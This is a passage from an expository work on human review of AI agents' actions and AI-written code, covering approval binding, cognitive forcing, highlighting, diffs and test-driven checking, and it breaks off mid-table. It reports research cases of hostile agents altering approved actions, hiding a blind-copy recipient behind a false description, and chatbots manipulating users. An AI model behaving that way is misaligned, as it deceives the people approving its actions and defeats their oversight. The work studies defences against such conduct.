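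On 21 February 2025, the same gap between display and action allowed thieves to take about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Several people at Bybit had to sign any transfer out of the wallet, and they reviewed transactions on a web page run by an outside supplier. The thieves had tampered with that page so that it showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, while the transaction the signers approved gave the thieves control of the wallet. Requiring several signatures gave little protection because the signers relied on the same false display. Their separate signing devices could have exposed the difference only if the devices had shown the transaction in a readable form and the signers had checked it.

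### Binding an approval to the exact action

A person who approves an AI agent's action based on a description the agent wrote is in a similar position to the Bybit signers. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, October 2026) tested a design in which the agent neither describes nor executes the action. The agent sends its request, such as an email or a payment, to a gateway, which is a program on a separate machine. The gateway puts the request into a standard form, stores it and computes a digest, which works like a fingerprint of the action. It then creates an approval card from the stored request and shows it on the user's phone. If the user approves, the phone signs the digest and the gateway carries out the stored request. If the agent later submits different details, the digests don't match and the gateway runs nothing.

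The researchers call the link between approval and action "effect binding". It makes the approved request a reference, so that software can check that the executed action is identical. European payment rules similarly require the code that authorises an online payment to be tied to the amount and the payee, and to become invalid if either changes. In the researchers' simulations, a hostile agent could change the details after approval in every trial when the approval covered a whole session, but in none when binding was used. They also examined existing software for building agents and found that four of the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure allowed the action to be changed after it was approved.

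Binding alone would not have protected Bybit, because the signatures covered exactly the transaction that ran. The display was false, which trusted rendering remedies by having software outside the agent's control draw the card from the request itself. In one test, a user asked the agent to email a report to their boss, and the agent added a blind copy to a stranger. The card's title named both recipients, although the agent's description mentioned only the boss. The card also shows hidden characters as visible codes. If a long run of blanks has pushed part of a command off the screen, the card replaces the blanks with a marker showing how many there were.

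Kodathala and colleagues gave both versions to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email with the blind copy when they read the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the descriptions and 98% from the cards. They also refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the cards and none when they read the descriptions. In most of those refusals, the models cited placeholder text the researchers had used in place of real messages. Excluding those refusals, the rate would be about 2%.

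The models were stricter with the cards, but strictness cannot explain the gain. They never caught a hidden recipient from the agent's description, because the description did not include one. In one case, an attack and a harmless request had identical descriptions, so no threshold could have separated them.

These tests involved no people, so they don't show how often a person would read the card. The researchers simulated two kinds of approver facing an agent that lied about its action. The first compared the display with the task, and attacks succeeded 54% of the time when it saw the agent's description and 3% when it saw the card. The second believed whatever the agent wrote. The card made no difference to this approver because it still included the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. Removing the box cut the attacks' success rate to 5%.

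Showing the card on a separate phone gave no measurable advantage over showing it on the agent's own machine. But no experiment included tampering with that machine's display, which is when a separate device would matter. Even the phone depends on the page being accurate, because it signs the digest without displaying what the digest covers.

### What exact comparison leaves to people

With the cards, the models most often missed attacks in which every detail was visible. They caught 88% of attacks in which the agent had replaced a value with another plausible one, compared with 100% of those with hidden recipients. The card accurately showed what would happen, but the models still had to decide whether the user had wanted it.

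The shop's owner would face the same problem. Software could confirm that the diff contains no hidden characters and that the merged change is exactly the one the owner approved. Both checks would pass despite the wrong comparison sign, because neither compares the rule with what the owner intended.

People can miss an error even when they know first-hand what was intended. *Usable String Matching* describes an experiment in which 241 people used voting machines that misprinted their paper ballots, and says that the experiment supports earlier evidence that people are poor at comparing a printed ballot with the screen. Software could make that comparison if the machine had stored the voter's choice correctly and only the printer was at fault, but if the machine itself is suspect, the voter's memory is the only trustworthy record.

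Even where a reference exists, someone has to decide which differences count. A program that checks a reformatted contract must ignore new line breaks and page numbers, but it should flag a moved comma or a clause that now falls under a different heading. Kodathala and colleagues' gateway relies on similar choices when it puts a request into standard form, for instance by converting email addresses to lower case. Rules that ignore too little will cause constant false alarms, while rules that ignore too much can make two different actions look the same, so that the comparison misses a real error every time it occurs.

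Within those limits, machine comparison can reduce what a person has to review. If an agent renames a function in 40 files and changes the behaviour of two others, a program can confirm that the name is the only change in the 40, and the reviewer can spend the time on the two. The interface should show exactly what the program compared. Skitka's students missed events when their aid gave no alert, and a reviewer who sees "40 files verified" may likewise assume that the other two files have been checked.

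## The case for making reviewers slow down and commit to a judgement

After software has made every comparison it can, a person still has to decide whether the output is what somebody wanted. Most interfaces let reviewers accept it with one click, although a proper check might take half an hour. Advocates of cognitive forcing see this quick acceptance as the main fault and want the interface to interrupt it. They believe reviewers could catch many of the errors they let through. Reviewers accept the AI's output without examining it because the AI has usually been right before.

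The idea comes partly from medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites evidence that wrong diagnoses very often result from bias and faulty reasoning about the available information, not from a lack of knowledge. Having to rule out a second diagnosis before settling on the first makes a doctor consider an alternative they already know about.

### What each device is meant to do

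The most direct method is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. If the shop's owner has already written "an order of exactly 50 euros ships free", they can check the agent's code against it. If they read `> 50` first, they may mistake it for the rule they asked for. An enforced delay gives people time to form their own view but doesn't require them to give an answer.

Other interfaces ask the reviewer why the output might be wrong, or what the AI must have assumed. An approve button doesn't require the reviewer to look for weaknesses. A checklist names the things to examine, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember them all. A tool can also occasionally plant an error and record whether the reviewer accepts it. This measures attention, and reviewers who know about it may also read more carefully.

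### Deciding first, waiting or asking for the answer

Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Participants chose each ingredient from a list of about ten. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace. In the rest, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing a different one.

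The experiment compared six conditions. In one, people had no AI. In two others, they saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. In the other three, which used cognitive forcing, people made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows which ingredient people chose to remove when the AI was wrong.

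| Condition | Right ingredient | The AI's wrong ingredient | Another wrong ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 8% | 64% | 27% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| No AI | 49% | not applicable | 51% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance by a quarter, but people still did much better on these questions without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so we can't tell from this experiment whether deciding first works better than waiting. The benefit was smaller when people had to get both the ingredient and its replacement right. They did this 9% of the time with forcing and 3% with immediate explanations. Overreliance on this measure fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

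Across all the questions, including those where the AI was right, people chose the correct ingredient to remove 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. One suggestion in four was wrong, and the gain on those questions alone should have raised the total by almost five points. People using the forcing designs therefore probably did about five points worse when the AI was right. That loss is smaller than the 16-point fall in following wrong suggestions, so they may have become better at telling good suggestions from bad ones as well as more suspicious.

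According to the paper's abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The detailed results are less clear. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI or wanted to use the system often. The better evidence is that people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, concludes that a team judging such designs only by user satisfaction will tend to remove the ones that work. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), the researcher Riva suggests that professionals making high-stakes decisions may tolerate the effort, whereas consumers usually abandon systems that demand it.

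Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the forcing devices raised their rate of fully correct decisions from 2% to 11%, while the change for everyone else was not significant. However, both groups improved at choosing which ingredient to remove.

### Asking what might be wrong

Choosing an ingredient takes one decision, whereas a coding agent may propose a plan with many steps. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing steps in the review of AI-written plans for tasks such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. Each of their 214 participants reviewed five plans and drafts based on them. Three of the plans each contained one planted error: an unsuitable step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

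Participants first rated how ready the work was. One group then picked a step in the plan and identified an assumption behind it. A second group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted error.

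People who identified assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and people who answered the "what if" question accepted the most. The difference between these groups was statistically significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who only clicked "Proceed". Doing both exercises brought no significant benefit either. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

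Ghosh and colleagues recommend asking about assumptions, but their further analysis weakens the case for doing so. After they adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, people who had identified assumptions had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people with no forcing step. The exercise may also have been too easy to complete without much thought, because participants could choose from assumptions that a language model had written and no answer counted as wrong.

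Another approach gives people only part of the AI's explanation, so that they have to work out the rest. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested this with 264 people finding the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance. But according to Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, the improvement was over no explanation, and showing the complete solution worked better still. People may therefore have benefited more from the information than from having to fill in the gaps.

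Poonsiriwong and colleagues' own experiment also casts doubt on the value of extra effort. They had 150 people plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards particular choices, for example by flattering them or favouring a brand. For some participants, a separate program monitored the conversation and warned them of manipulation. People without the program followed 71.7% of the chatbot's manipulative recommendations, while people who received warnings as the manipulation happened followed 53.7%. Those who also had to write a response to each warning followed 63.0%, which was not significantly different from either of the other figures. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't show that writing made the warnings less effective, but it gives no sign that writing helped.

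Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite a clearer failure, in an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into the judgements of 373 participants, particularly those less inclined towards effortful thinking. Anyone in the meal experiment could see the bread or rice that the AI had overlooked, but a person judging whether a patient will become violent has no such visible fact to check, and thinking harder may only give them more reasons to agree with the AI.

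### Telling reviewers what to look for

The strongest result for code comes from a much lighter intervention. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people, most of them experienced developers, to review a code change containing two security vulnerabilities: an error message that revealed sensitive information and an unsafe encryption method. The researchers told everyone to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, so they were in the position of someone reviewing a pull request that had passed its automated checks.

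One group received no further guidance. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same instruction and a checklist, which was general for one group and tailored to the change and its vulnerabilities for the other. They had to mark each item "yes", "no" or "irrelevant", and the interface warned them if they tried to finish with items unanswered.

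The instruction alone made reviewers eight times as likely to detect the vulnerabilities. Neither checklist significantly improved on that, even though the tailored one covered the problems in the code. Braz and colleagues cite mixed results from earlier research on checklists. In one experiment, students using checklists found more problems with half as many false positives, but several other experiments found no significant difference.

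*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) summarises an earlier experiment by Braz and others that suggests the same thing. Several developers missed a common, easily detected vulnerability, but many of them found it once the researchers told them that the change contained one. That is a stronger hint than any real reviewer gets, because it rules out the possibility that the code is fine. The developers were also seeing the code for the second time.

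These experiments partly support the argument for cognitive forcing, because they show that the reviewers had knowledge they weren't using. They give less support to the idea that the remedy is to slow people down, because the instruction gave reviewers a different goal and worked without any delay or compulsory answer. It would be harder to write an equivalent instruction for every kind of near miss. "Focus on security", for example, would not lead anyone to check the shop's delivery rule. A higher detection rate also doesn't show how often the instruction would make reviewers object to safe code.

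### Planting wrong suggestions

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, used planted errors to study attention while people write code. Their tool, Clover, suggests the next line as a programmer types, and pressing Tab accepts it. They gave 55 students on an introductory programming course up to an hour to solve one Java problem with Clover. Without telling the students, they made it occasionally suggest a line that didn't fit what the student was trying to do. A student who needed `count++`, which adds one to a counter, might see `count--`, which subtracts one.

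A student failed the check by accepting the planted line, either with Tab or by typing it out, without immediately changing it. The paper charts the students' failure rates but gives no average. Students who accepted a larger share of all suggestions with Tab tended to fail more of the checks, with a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect match. Students who looked at suggestions for longer before acting tended to fail fewer, but that correlation was weak, at −0.26.

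The strong correlation is partly built in, because anyone who accepts nearly everything will also accept the planted lines. It therefore reflects how lenient students were rather than how well they could spot bad lines. Time is also an ambiguous signal. Hutchison and colleagues point out that an experienced programmer may reject a poor suggestion at a glance, while a beginner may spend a long time on it without understanding it.

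Whether students failed the checks had little to do with how well they solved the problem, perhaps because they could correct a bad line later. The experiment used planted errors only as a measurement, so it doesn't show that planting errors makes people more careful. Hutchison and colleagues suggest that a future version could tell students how they did. A team that planted errors in real pull requests would also need a reliable way to remove any that reviewers approved.

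### When the required step becomes a habit

Jarmak warns that a forcing step might improve the average result in an experiment while teaching experienced reviewers to type meaningless text. Someone who has to explain every approval may soon write "looks good" each time. Jarmak offers no data on how often this happens, and the experiments with forcing steps were too short to find out. Buçinca and colleagues' participants finished in about 15 minutes and Ghosh and colleagues' in about an hour, whereas a programmer might have to complete the same step thousands of times.

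Jarmak proposes asking reviewers for a claim that somebody can check, since they can answer "Have you reviewed this?" with just a tick. For a change to access rights, Jarmak would ask which boundary moved and which refused request showed that it still held. The shop's interface could ask the owner which order total is the first to qualify for free delivery, and which test covers it. The owner might still answer incorrectly, but it would be harder to answer without thinking about the 50-euro threshold.

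Jarmak would also limit such questions to moments when people are likely to accept too quickly. In a study of 20 programmers by Barke and colleagues, those who already knew what they wanted used AI suggestions to go faster and checked them only lightly, while those still looking for an approach compared and rejected more suggestions. An interface can't observe this difference directly, but it could respond to signs such as a very quick approval of a large change. Jarmak treats the idea as a hypothesis for coding agents because Barke and colleagues studied single suggestions, and notes that a quick decision may reflect expertise.

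### Why extra thought cannot supply missing knowledge

A pause helps only if the reviewer can use it to think of the right problem. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, cognitive forcing made people follow the AI's errors less often, but their other mistakes stayed at about a quarter of their choices. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment with planted code defects, most people who missed a defect had already made an extra check but had tested the wrong thing. Thirty more seconds might only have given them time for another test of the same kind.

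Two sets of results suggest that a reminder to think about security helps only people who know what to look for. It helped Braz and colleagues' reviewers because many of them could recognise an unsafe encryption method once they were looking for one. Mousavi and colleagues' developers had a similar reminder, but all of them left out the server check, presumably because few knew that it was necessary. In an earlier study by Naiakshina and colleagues, which Braz and colleagues cite, an explicit request for secure password storage helped some students but not all. Of the 20 who received the request, 12 achieved some level of security, compared with none of the 20 who did not receive it.

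A question is also less likely to expose an error if the reviewer doesn't know what the code is meant to do. The shop's owner knows that an order of exactly 50 euros should ship free, so asking the owner about that order would probably expose the error. An outside reviewer who has seen only the code might read `> 50` and confidently repeat the mistake, answering that free delivery starts above 50 euros. A more specific question can direct attention to the boundary, but its writer must already suspect a problem there, and the reviewer still needs the owner's request to know the answer.

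## The case for marking the code that needs attention

A reviewer can test for a specific problem only after suspecting one, and a standard diff does little to raise suspicion. It shows every added line in the same green, whether the line sets a price or writes a log message. Some researchers and tool designers therefore want the display to direct reviewers to the code that matters. They argue that people have limited attention and would catch more errors if they spent less of it on routine lines. Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment supports this explanation for missed errors, because most of the people who missed a defect had checked the wrong thing.

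### How a tool chooses what to mark

A language model writes code one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one. The picked token's probability is called its generation probability. An editor can highlight every token whose generation probability falls below a threshold. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already calculated the probabilities.

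Another method highlights the tokens that a programmer is most likely to change or delete. Developers train a separate "edit model" to predict these tokens, using AI-written code and the corrections people made to it.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared the two methods. They took flawed solutions to three short Python problems from Codex, an OpenAI model of the time. They had nine programmers correct the solutions, six to each problem, and marked the tokens that at least four of the six had changed, rather than train a general edit model. They set the threshold for generation probability so that both methods marked about the same amount of text. Thirty programmers at a large technology company then corrected all three solutions, one without marks and one with each kind of mark, with a limit of ten minutes each.

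| Tokens marked | Average time | Tests passed | Characters added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38% | 149 |
| Low generation probability | 9.6 minutes | 30% | 122 |
| Likely to be edited | 8.6 minutes | 50% | 92 |

Marking tokens with a low generation probability brought no measurable benefit. People worked faster with the edit marks than with the probability marks. They also worked faster with the edit marks than with no marks, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The time limit may have hidden a larger difference, since 44% of attempts ran out of time with the edit marks, compared with 70% in each of the other two conditions. The number of tests passed did not differ significantly between conditions.

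The edit marks also affected which code participants changed. They changed or deleted 64.7% of the tokens with edit marks, compared with 46.5% of the same tokens when unmarked. For the probability marks, the figures were 26.1% when marked and 23.2% when unmarked. Highlighting therefore had little effect unless it fell on something a programmer might want to change. One participant recalled seeing probability marks on every second or third line and ignoring them as noise.

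These results are close to a best case for edit marks, because the marks came from people who had already corrected the same three solutions. Some of the errors were also obvious, such as keywords that don't exist in Python. A tool for reviewing near misses would have to predict subtler corrections in code that nobody has seen.

### Why a confident model leaves its error unmarked

Generation probability measures how likely a token is to follow the request and the code so far, which is different from how likely it is to be right. A new variable might have a dozen good names, so each can have a low probability without being a mistake. In the shop's code, the model might give the incorrect `>` a probability of 95% after `if order_total`, because programmers often write rules that way. The highlighting would then skip the error and perhaps mark a harmless name nearby.

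The highlighting might mark the `>` in the shop owner's code, since comparison signs were among the tokens that often had low probabilities in the Codex solutions. But it marked correct signs too, so a mark there would be weak evidence of an error.

An edit model learns from the corrections people make, so it cannot learn to mark mistakes that people overlook, as Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge. If most reviewers accept `> 50`, the operator will appear in the records as code that needs no change. Those records are least reliable for near misses like this one.

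In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) measured how well several signals locate errors. They had GPT-4o and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, attempt 1,775 programming problems. When a solution failed its tests, they used stronger models to look for the smallest correction that would make it pass, which in one example changed only a `>=`. They tested whether each signal gave correct lines more confidence than lines that needed correcting. Given one line of each kind, a useless signal would rank them correctly half the time.

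Generation probability ranked the lines correctly 61% of the time for GPT-4o's code and 55% for Qwen's. A probe is a small classifier trained to recognise faulty code from the numbers inside a language model as it processes the text. Probes ranked the lines correctly 76% to 78% of the time for GPT-4o's code and 82% to 83% for Qwen's. But the rate fell to between 57% and 66% when probes trained only on other sets of problems were tested on functions from real GitHub projects, so a team would probably need to train its probe on examples of errors in code like its own. Both models are old, and the experiment involved no reviewers, so it shows how accurate the marks could be but not whether they would help reviewers.

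### Showing the alternatives

A mark is more useful if it comes with a reason. Some programmers in the Codex experiment complained that a highlight didn't tell them whether to delete the token, add something or rewrite the line. *HiLDe* (Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool designed to fix both this problem and the poor choice of what to mark. The tool takes the most likely alternatives at each step and generates the line that would follow from each. A second language model explains how the alternative differs, classifies the difference as significant, minor or incorrect, and scores its importance. The tool raises or lowers its measure of uncertainty accordingly, so it marks a choice between two security methods but not one between two variable names.

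A programmer who selects a marked token sees the alternatives with their explanations. In the shop's case, the list might contain `>=` and a note that orders of exactly 50 euros would then ship free. The owner would only have to recognise that this is what they wanted, without having to think of the case themselves. But the list contains only the model's most likely alternatives, so it will omit the right answer if the model assigned it too low a probability.

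Eighteen programmers used HiLDe for some security-related tasks and an ordinary AI assistant for others. With HiLDe, they produced significantly fewer vulnerabilities, and caught and corrected significantly more. Most of the programmers were students, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which the model was likely to write insecure code. The experiment tested the whole tool, so the improvement may come more from the explained alternatives than from the highlighting.

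Maddila and colleagues describe Spotlight, a feature of Meta's code review system that marks whole regions of a diff. A language model proposes places that deserve scrutiny, a second pass removes the weak proposals, and the interface shows the most serious few with a reason for each. The researchers tested Spotlight on 208 diffs in which human reviewers had found a real problem. At least one of its top five marks fell on a known problem in 9.8% of the diffs, compared with 3.0% for the company's existing AI reviewer. Someone who read only the marked regions would therefore have missed the known problem in about nine diffs out of ten.

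Spotlight raised some concern about 58% of these diffs, compared with 24% for the older reviewer. The published scores imply that it also raised concerns about roughly 38% of the 90 diffs with no known problem, compared with 5% for the older reviewer. On those figures, Spotlight's d′ is about 0.5 and the older reviewer's is about 0.9, so Spotlight raised concerns more often but was worse at telling the two groups of diffs apart. Some of the diffs with no known problem may contain problems that nobody noticed, which would make both systems look worse than they are.

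### Removing changes that don't matter

A display can also direct attention by showing less. Suppose the shop already has the correct rule, with `>=`, and the owner asks the agent to limit free delivery to Germany. The agent puts the rule inside a new condition and alters the sign by mistake:

```
- if order_total >= 50:
-     delivery_fee = 0
+ if country == "DE":
+     if order_total > 50:
+         delivery_fee = 0
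```

An ordinary diff compares the files line by line, so it shows two lines removed and three added, even though the last line was only indented. A structural diff first converts each version into a syntax tree, which records how the parts of a program fit together. For example, a condition contains a comparison and an action, and the comparison contains two values and a sign. The diff then matches the parts of the two trees and marks only the ones that differ. Here it would show a new condition around the old rule and one changed sign. A structural diff can ignore both indentation and line breaks within a statement, while many ordinary diff displays can ignore only indentation.

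Renaming and moving code also clutter a diff. Programmers call these changes refactoring if they don't alter what the program does. When an agent moves a function to another file, an ordinary diff shows a long deletion in one file and a long addition in the other. To find a small change inside the function, such as an altered sign, the reviewer has to compare the two blocks by eye. A refactoring-aware diff pairs the blocks, labels the function as moved and marks whatever changed inside it. It can also collapse files in which the agent only changed a name.

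These displays have a firmer basis than highlighting by probability because they mark actual differences. They use the old version as a partial reference, so they can expose an error only if the old version had the correct code. They would not have helped with the shop's original change, which had no earlier rule to compare with. Folding can also hide a change of logic that the software has wrongly classified as a rename. A shorter diff gives reviewers more time for the remaining changes without showing them what to check.

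### The order of files

Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, so a file's name affects when people read it. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether that matters. They asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five files of similar length, with one bug in the first file and another in the last. About half the participants saw those two files swapped. The researchers didn't mention the bugs beforehand.

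One bug closely resembled the shop's. Customers at membership levels 2 to 4 were supposed to get a 10% discount, but the code tested for levels greater than 2, so customers at level 2 got none. A comment above the code stated the correct rule. The bug was found by 34 of 56 people (61%) when this file came first and by 18 of 50 (36%) when it came last. The other bug was a missing instruction that made the program apply the wrong shipping cost. People found it 52% of the time in the first file and 43% in the last, but the difference was not significant.

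Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. Most seemed unaware that position mattered, as 73% said it had not influenced whether they found the discount bug. The experiment gives no false alarm rate, but stricter judgement alone probably doesn't explain the effect, because everyone reviewed the same files and only the order differed.

The pattern is much weaker in public records. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects. Among files that someone later changed again, it counted a file as having had a bug if the message for the next change contained a word such as "fix" or "error". By this measure, 56.7% of files in first position had a bug, compared with 61.5% of files in thirtieth position. The correlation between position and bugs was about 0.02. The measure can also count many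 repairs unrelated to the earlier review, and files late in the alphabet may differ from early ones in other ways.

The same researchers previously surveyed 1,355 developers, and only 10.2% thought alphabetical order was best. Many wanted related files to appear together. Another option is to put the riskiest file first, but some file always has to come last, so a new order mostly moves attention from one file to another. Reordering improves a review only if the tool can identify the file that needs attention, and highlighting has the same problem.

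### Revealing code in meaningful pieces

Some AI tools display code gradually as the model writes it. In *From Tokens to Structure*, Su, Brasser and colleagues (2026) used eye tracking to test whether the way code appears changes how people read it. They showed 53 people with basic or intermediate programming experience three short Java programs. One appeared all at once, one character by character, and one in meaningful segments. In the segmented version, a loop's outline came first, then the starting value, the condition for continuing and the step, and finally the instructions inside. Participants watched each program for up to 34 seconds and then answered questions about it.

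The 44 people with usable eye-tracking data moved their eyes around more when the whole program was visible. When code appeared gradually, they looked at fewer places, for longer each time, and read more nearly in order. Their eyes rested longer when the code appeared in segments than when it appeared one character at a time. Several participants said that segments helped them see the program's structure, but average scores hardly differed. Recall was 4.36 with segments and 4.43 with characters, and comprehension was 5.00 with segments and 4.93 with characters.

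If the shop's rule appeared this way, `order_total > 50` would be on the screen by itself for a moment before the line that sets the fee to zero, and the owner might look at it for longer. But Su and colleagues did not ask anyone to find bugs, and the participants in Khojah and colleagues' experiment who spent longer on supposedly AI-written code showed no sign of reading it more closely. The researchers also said the quiz scores were close to the maximum, so the quiz may have been too easy to reveal a difference in understanding.

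### Reviewing a change across many files

Highlighting tokens is of limited use to a reviewer who has ten changed files and doesn't yet know how they fit together. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) asked practitioners to design a better way of reviewing such changes. In the first workshop, 17 practitioners listed 64 difficulties with AI-written changes and sorted them into four groups. The group about trust received 12 of the 17 votes for "dangerous". Participants objected, for example, that an agent presents all its code with equal confidence, so a careful reviewer has to read every line equally closely.

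Seven of them returned to sketch solutions, which the researchers turned into a prototype with three levels. A reviewer first sees an overview of the change and the reasons for it, then an estimate of the risk in each file, and finally the code, divided into "chunks". A chunk is the smallest set of changes, possibly across several files, that can be applied together without breaking the program or its tests. If the agent changed the delivery rule and also reorganised the shop's address form, the reviewer could judge the two separately.

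The participants proposed estimating risk from a project's history, rating code as riskier if people have seldom changed it. That could draw attention to an edit in a long-untouched payment file, but a newly added delivery rule has no history. The participants also wanted an AI "judge" to mark code with traffic lights, so the marks would depend on another model's output.

The researchers then showed a video of the prototype to 43 practitioners, about a third of whom had taken part in the workshops. They discarded another 54 responses as AI-generated. Average ratings for the three levels ranged from 3.50 to 3.91 out of 5, with the chunks rated highest, and 63% expected the tool to reduce review effort. Nobody reviewed code with the prototype, so the ratings measure practitioners' interest in trying it, not whether they would catch more errors with it.

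### What happens to the unmarked code

Marks could make a review worse if people assume that unmarked code is correct. Several participants in the Codex experiment made this assumption. One said, "I'll just assume it thinks it's fine if it's not highlighted." The traffic lights in the practitioners' prototype would encourage the same assumption, because a green light means that the code is probably right. Marks also cannot highlight code that is missing. In one of the Codex solutions, the edit marks highlighted a wrong character but not the missing code for a special case.

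The evidence that this harms reviews is thin. Three of the nine people with edit marks on that solution fixed the marked character but submitted the program without the special case. Three of the ten with probability marks and two of the eleven with no marks made the same mistake. Those with edit marks who made it submitted sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 9.1 for probability marks and 7.5 for no marks, but there were only three of them.

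The edit marks don't seem to have discouraged people from editing unmarked code. People with the marks left 87.1% of the unmarked tokens unchanged, while people without any marks left 79.3% of all tokens unchanged. But the second percentage includes the tokens that the edit marks would have picked out, which were the ones most in need of correction. The paper's other figures imply that without those tokens, the second percentage would also be about 87%. Edits are only a rough measure of attention, though, and the experiment did not compare how often people found errors in marked and unmarked code.

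Fregnan and colleagues cite a more reassuring experiment by Spadini and others on ordinary review comments. Reviewers who saw an existing comment about one bug did not overlook other kinds of bugs, and the comment reminded them of a type of error they didn't usually look for. However, highlights over a whole diff can look like a complete list of the places to check, whereas a comment explains a particular problem.

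The file-order experiment shows that reviewers without marks don't spread their attention evenly either. A mark that draws someone away from the last file may do little harm if they were barely reading it. The objection is stronger when an organisation treats the absence of marks as permission to skip a review. At Meta, if the system finds little drift from the author's intent and Spotlight marks nothing, the author can confirm that the change is correct and merge it without a colleague reviewing it first. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody had traced a defect to a change that its author had reviewed in this system. But programmers later undid 0.33% of these changes, compared with 0.17% of standard ones. Programmers chose whether to use the new process, and the paper doesn't give the number of changes behind either percentage, so the difference could be due to chance or to the kind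 of work involved.

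## The case for judging what the code does instead of how it reads

If an interface marks a line such as `order_total > 50`, the reviewer still has to work out what the line does. The result, a delivery charge of 4.90 euros on an order of exactly 50 euros, is harder to misread. The shop's owner can tell that this is wrong without knowing any programming. Some researchers therefore want review interfaces to run the code and show people examples of what it does for them to confirm or reject.

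Many people already judge AI-written code by running it. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 accounts in which researchers who program, most of them at US universities, described one task and how they had checked the AI's work. In 52.8% of the accounts the researcher had run the code, while only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% a review by someone else. The researchers' confidence in their check was not reliably related to the method they had used. It was more closely related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves.

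Running the code reveals the error only if the input triggers it, and an order of 60 euros would not. Advocates of judging code by its behaviour want software to find an input that does, here an order of 50 euros, and show it to the owner.

### Finding the case that separates the candidates

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, presented a system called TiCoder that does this before the user sees any code. When the user asks for a function, a language model writes several candidate programs and a set of tests, each of which pairs an input with a proposed output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate. It then scores each test by how evenly it divides them:

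score = smaller group ÷ larger group

Each test divides the candidates into those that pass and those that fail. A test that all candidates pass scores 0, and one that splits them in half scores 1.

Suppose the model writes four candidates for the shop. They differ in the comparison sign and in whether they compare the total with 50 euros before or after applying a discount voucher. The table shows the delivery fee each one charges.

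| Order | `>`, before voucher | `>=`, before voucher | `>`, after voucher | `>=`, after voucher | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 euros, no voucher | free | free | free | free | 0 |
| 50 euros, no voucher | 4.90 | free | 4.90 | free | 1 |
| 55 euros, 10-euro voucher | free | free | 4.90 | 4.90 | 1 |

Asking the owner about the 60-euro order that the shop's agent used in its own test wouldn't narrow the choice, because all four candidates give the same result for it. Asking about an order of exactly 50 euros eliminates two of them, whatever the owner answers. If the owner confirms that this order ships free, TiCoder discards the two candidates that use `>`. The answer to the voucher question then leaves one program and settles a point that the original request left open.

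If a case makes no sense, such as an order with a negative total, the user can also say so, and TiCoder discards no candidates. When it reaches its question limit or runs out of tests, it lists the remaining candidates, starting with those that pass the most tests. It also gives the user the approved tests to keep.

TiCoder chooses questions on which the candidates disagree, so it can overlook near misses in which every candidate makes the same error. If the model writes `>` all four times, the 50-euro order scores 0.

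### The TiCoder experiment

Fifteen people, PhD students and Microsoft staff, each completed three short Python tasks. Each task had five candidate programs, one correct and four with mistakes that GPT-3.5 had made. Participants had to pick the correct program or say that none was correct.

Participants used a different assistant for each task. The first displayed all five candidates at once. The second began by showing two tests and asking whether each was right. The third showed only the tests' inputs and asked the participant to supply the outputs. Correct answers removed one or two of the five candidates.

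| Assistant | Correct | Average time | Reported workload, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five candidates | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
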